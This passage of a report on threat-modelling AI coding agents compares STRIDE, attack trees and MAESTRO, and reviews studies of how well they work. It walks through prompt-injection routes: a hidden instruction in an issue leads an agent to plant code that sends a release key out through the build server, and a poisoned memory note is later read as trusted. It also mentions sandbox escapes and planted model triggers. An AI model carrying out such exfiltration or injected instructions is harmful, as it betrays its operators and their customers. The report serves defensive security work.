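A separate letter A would group AC-01, AC-10 and AC-23, although their preventive controls are different: a limited token, a check on tool descriptions, and labels that record where text came from. Anyone looking for all the weaknesses in the company's tokens would then have to search under A as well as the other letters. Having to fill in a seventh row would keep a reviewer from forgetting prompt injection, but a team can get the same benefit by asking about injection wherever outside text enters a prompt and filing the answer under one of the original letters.

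### Following one issue to the build server

Schneider mainly objects to reviewing each part of a system separately. He imagines a review of an office assistant that approves its mailbox, document search, planner and tool connections one by one. An attack like EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that required no action from the victim, could still succeed because it doesn't need any of those parts to break.

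The invoicing company could have a similar problem with the build server that tests the agent's branches. Suppose this server also holds the key for publishing releases to customers. An outsider hides an instruction in the issue about the date bug, and the agent adds a harmful line to the date function. The line does nothing in the agent's sandbox. But when the build server runs the tests, the tests call the date function, and the line sends the release key to the outsider.

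An element-by-element review of the original diagram might produce these answers:

| Element | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flow 2, the issue | T: Could somebody alter it on the way? | No. The connection is encrypted |
| Harness | E: Could the contributor gain more rights? | No. Only accounts with write access can assign tasks |
| Shell | E: Could the agent's code reach the host? | The virtual machine prevents it |
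| Workspace | T: Could somebody change the source files? | Yes, but that is the agent's job, and a developer reviews the changes before merging |
| Flow 8, the branch | I: Could private code reach outsiders? | The token can write only to the private repository |

Each answer is reasonable, but the attack still works. The diagram ends at the code host, so the review doesn't cover the build server, which the company added later to check the agent's work.

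An attack tree starts from the other end, with the attacker's goal, and breaks it down into the steps needed to reach it. Some steps are all necessary, while others are alternatives. Here the goal is to obtain the release key, and all four numbered steps are necessary:

1. Harmful code gets into the agent's branch. Either the agent writes it because of the issue, or a hostile package does.
2. The build server runs the code before a person has reviewed it.
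3. The tests run where they can read the release key.
4. The key leaves the build server. Either the server can contact any address, or the tests can print the key in a report that outsiders can read.

Steps 1 and 4 each have two alternatives, so there are four complete routes. Limiting the addresses the server can contact blocks two of them. Moving the release key to a machine that never runs unreviewed code blocks all four, because every route needs step 3.

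The tree leads to the build server quickly because it starts with the question of who holds the release key. It also shows which single change would help most. But it doesn't cover whether somebody could alter the audit log or whether the model provider keeps private code, because neither is part of this goal. The element-by-element review covers both. To cover them with trees, somebody would first have to think of each goal.

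The team missed the build server because the diagram omitted it, not because of a flaw in the six categories. Once the server is on the diagram, the team has to ask whether the agent's code could gain privileges there, and it clearly could.

Kohnfelder and Garg did expect attacks with several steps. They write that such a chain usually has one weakest link, and that threat analysis helps to find and improve it. This works well if one part is faulty. In the example, running tests and holding a release key are each normal for a build server, and the danger comes from doing both on the same machine. Schneider is therefore right that a team can miss such a threat by examining each part alone. He proposes applying STRIDE to the whole attack path, which answers his own objection well.

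Schneider says choosing the goal is the hard part of building a tree, because a vague goal like "attacker compromises the agent" leads to vague steps. He writes each goal as a short story about an unwanted user. For the invoicing company, it might be: "As an outside contributor, I want the build server to send me the release key, so that I can send altered software to customers." Schneider also treats every agent as a possible unwanted user, whether it goes wrong by itself or somebody turns it against its owner. That would cover AC-24, which has no attacker.

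The invoicing company could reasonably keep the element-by-element review for the whole system and draw trees for the few outcomes it fears most, such as a stolen release key or a deleted database.

### Boundaries that move

Bishop Fox uses an agent that books flights to show when the roles in a diagram stop being clear. The simplest version looks up approved airlines and travellers' details in an internal database. STRIDE works well for this version, and replacing the agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats. A later version also contacts airlines' systems and can change the company's approval records. An airline's reply could then influence a program that the rest of the company trusts.

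The invoicing company keeps its boundaries fairly stable by fixing the list of MCP servers. A new server needs approval, and the team updates the diagram at the same time. This answers the objection only for companies willing to restrict their agents this way. If a company let its agents find and install their own tools, its diagram might be wrong within an hour, and nobody could review every version. That company would depend even more on limits that apply whatever the agent loads, such as the virtual machine and the proxy.

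Memory is harder to draw. Suppose the invoicing company lets the agent keep notes between sessions. On Monday the agent reads an outsider's issue and saves a sentence from it. On Thursday the agent reads that sentence in another session, where it looks like the agent's own advice. The diagram needs one new data store and two flows, which add 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 STRIDE questions. One covers tampering with the notes, so the analysis does include this threat. However, the diagram shows only where the notes are stored, and two notes in the same file may deserve very different levels of trust. The harness would need to label each note with its origin, as it already does for text it passes to subagents.

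Bishop Fox mentions a simpler approach, in which some organisations assume from the start that their own agents are insider threats. They draw the boundary around the agent and keep it there, regardless of what the agent has read or which tools it has loaded. The invoicing company's virtual machine serves the same purpose. The drawback is that people or other programs have to check everything the agent produces before relying on it.

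### What the alternatives add

MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. A team lists the threats in each layer, then looks for attacks that cross from one layer to another. For the invoicing company, the first layer is probably the most useful, because it includes hidden triggers planted in a model during training, a threat missing from all 24 records. The company can't inspect its provider's model, so it would have to record the threat as a residual risk and rely on the same limits as for prompt injection.

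People can still disagree about how to classify a threat by layer, though. Bishop Fox places an agent with too much access to approval records in layer 6 in one example and layer 4 in another. It also classifies the second example as tampering under STRIDE. Huang presents no test of whether MAESTRO helps teams find more threats.

STRIDE-AI keeps the six letters but gives them new meanings. (Mauri and Damiani published a different method with the same name in 2021.) The new definitions suit companies that train or host models, but they leave out many of the threats to a coding agent:

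| STRIDE category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | A coding-agent threat it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a model | A commenter claims to be a maintainer |
| Tampering | Poisoning data or a model | A plugin's files differ from the reviewed version |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from | A developer denies approving a command |
| Information disclosure | Recovering training data from a model | A hostile test sends out a service key |
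| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources | An agent deletes the production database |
| Elevation of privilege | Getting past a model's safety training | An editor on the host runs a file that the agent wrote |

Some security teams extend STRIDE with lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one part of a system to reach another. Huang also lists it among the threats that cross MAESTRO's layers. It is useful for coding agents because it prompts the team to ask where the agent's code goes next. That question would have led the invoicing company to consider its build server.

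The abbreviation "STRIDE+LM" can be misleading. In *Agentic AI Security*, Novack (2025) uses LM for "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding". He finds that 7 of 25 threats on two OWASP lists can fall into these categories. That leaves 18 (72%) for the original six, even though Novack works for a company that sells AI security products and argues for extending STRIDE. Lack of accountability also overlaps with repudiation, since both make it hard to establish who is responsible for an action.

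### Testing STRIDE-AI on one chatbot

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The researchers prepared 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five types of attack, and ran each prompt three times. At first, 80% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 15% after they removed markup from retrieved documents and enclosed emails in labels that separated them from instructions.

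This measures how well those two defences worked. A team using ordinary STRIDE, or no method at all, might have chosen the same defences, and the researchers had no comparison group. They also didn't measure how many threats their method missed. Some of the figures can't be exact. Each attack type had 30 responses, and no whole number of them gives the 85% success rate reported for role-play attacks.

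The test can't validate the method for coding agents because the reviewers judged only the chatbot's replies. A coding agent does harm through commands, files and packages, and a hostile package can steal a key without affecting what the model writes. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz list their reliance on a single case study as a primary limitation.

### An audit that started from STRIDE

Zhang and colleagues' audit of OpenClaw gives a better idea of how STRIDE can help with a real agent. They turned four of its threats into five categories of programming flaw:

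| STRIDE threat | Category in the audit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Prompt handling | Outside text contaminates the agent's memory |
| Tampering | Tool and skill execution | A file path leads outside the intended folder |
| Elevation of privilege | Permission and isolation | A tool runs without a sandbox |
| Information disclosure | Network and communication | A credential appears in a log |
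| Spoofing | Authentication and authorisation | The program doesn't check who sent a request |

The researchers left out denial of service, which they couldn't observe by scanning source code, and repudiation, which concerns audit logs and not the flaws they were looking for. They then wrote rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that scan source code for flaws. They drew on 229 published OpenClaw flaws for the rules and tested them on 217 flaws published later.

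Two measures are useful here. Recall is the share of real flaws that a method finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are correct:

recall = correct findings ÷ all real flaws

precision = correct findings ÷ all findings

| Scanner | Recall with general rules | Recall with the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The new rules were especially good at detecting symbolic-link flaws. They found 13 of the 15 across both sets of flaws, while Semgrep's general rules found none. They were much weaker on incomplete lists of forbidden operations, the kind of flaw that let agents out of Antigravity's sandbox. Scanners can detect dangerous code more easily than a missing list entry. CodeQL found half of the 16 incomplete lists, and Semgrep found fewer.

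These recall figures may be too high. The researchers counted a flaw as found if a rule flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix it, even if the alert was about something else. Precision was low. The two scanners produced 7,229 alerts on OpenClaw's current code, and only 6 of the 50 that the researchers checked (12%) matched the problem the rule described. At five minutes each, checking Semgrep's 3,473 alerts alone would take about 289 hours.

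The audit shows that rules written for agents find many flaws that general rules miss. The audit is weaker evidence for STRIDE, because the rules came from past flaws and the researchers didn't compare their categories with a set derived in another way. They also excluded the category that covers resource exhaustion, but 17 of the 446 flaws in the two sets involved it, so they had to put those flaws in the nearest remaining category.

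### How many threats people find

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied how well people use STRIDE in a university setting, measuring precision, recall and the number of correct threats found per hour. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) describe these results as similar to those of later experiments, but warn that the conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

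Mbaka and Tuma repeated an earlier experiment that compared two ways of using STRIDE. Some teams examined each element of a diagram, and others examined each interaction between elements. In the replication, 45 master's students worked in 22 teams on a home monitoring system. Most were new to threat modelling, and they had about two hours.

| | Earlier experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 110 | 45 |
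| Precision, by element | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Precision, by interaction | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per hour, by element | 4.35 | 2.5 |
| Correct threats per hour, by interaction | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision or speed between the two methods. The earlier one found a significant difference in recall, but the replication couldn't measure recall because it didn't count the threats that teams missed. These results don't show that examining interactions, which might answer Schneider's objection, makes people more accurate.

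Precision also varied widely between teams. One team listed 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones. Across all teams, 123 of the 353 listed threats were correct, or about 35%. Some of the others may have been real threats, because Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as incorrect if the students hadn't described it properly.

In both experiments, the students identified fewer cases of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four categories. Both categories matter for coding agents, because it can be hard to tell who made a change and because a host program may run an agent's file. A team of beginners should probably spend extra time on them.

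Professionals may make fewer outright mistakes, but their threat descriptions can still be vague. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) reports a case study with the automotive industry in which a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats. The researchers judged 12 correct and none incorrect, and excluded the other 15 because their descriptions didn't contain enough information. This gives a precision of 100%, which falls to 44% (12 of 27) if the excluded threats count as failures. A team using a variant called eSTRIDE documented 13 threats, all correct. With only one team for each method, the difference could easily come from the people involved.

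### Language models that write threat models

ASTRIDE is also the name of a program that produces threat models automatically. Three AI models list the threats in a picture of a system, and a fourth combines their results. Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams with labelled threats to train the first three, keeping a sixth of the diagrams for testing.

In the examples shown, the models listed more threats after training. One that had found only prompt injection before training also found poisoned context and unsafe tool calls afterwards. Bandara and colleagues describe the program as accurate but report no precision or recall, so a longer list could mean that the model has become better at finding threats or that it has learned to name the same threats for every agent. The researchers also note signs of overfitting, where a model learns details of its training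 examples that don't apply elsewhere.

A model could instead help people check threats that are already listed. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) describes an experiment to test whether diagrams and language models help with this. It is a registered report, meaning that the researchers set out their methods before collecting the data. If models help, they would address the low precision in the student experiments, but not the threats that nobody listed.

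The invoicing company can run its own small test. It removes five known abuse cases from a copy of its threat model, gives a language model the diagram, and counts how many of the five the language model finds and how many of its other suggestions are wrong. The company should use cases it has never published, since the language model may have been trained on public ones.

All of these studies measure whether people or programs find threats, and none tracks whether the systems later had fewer incidents. Practitioners in earlier research agreed that threat analysis makes products more secure, but that is an opinion, and a team can identify a threat correctly and never fix it. A study of incidents would have to compare many similar teams over several years, because serious incidents are rare and a team that monitors its agents more closely will discover more of them.
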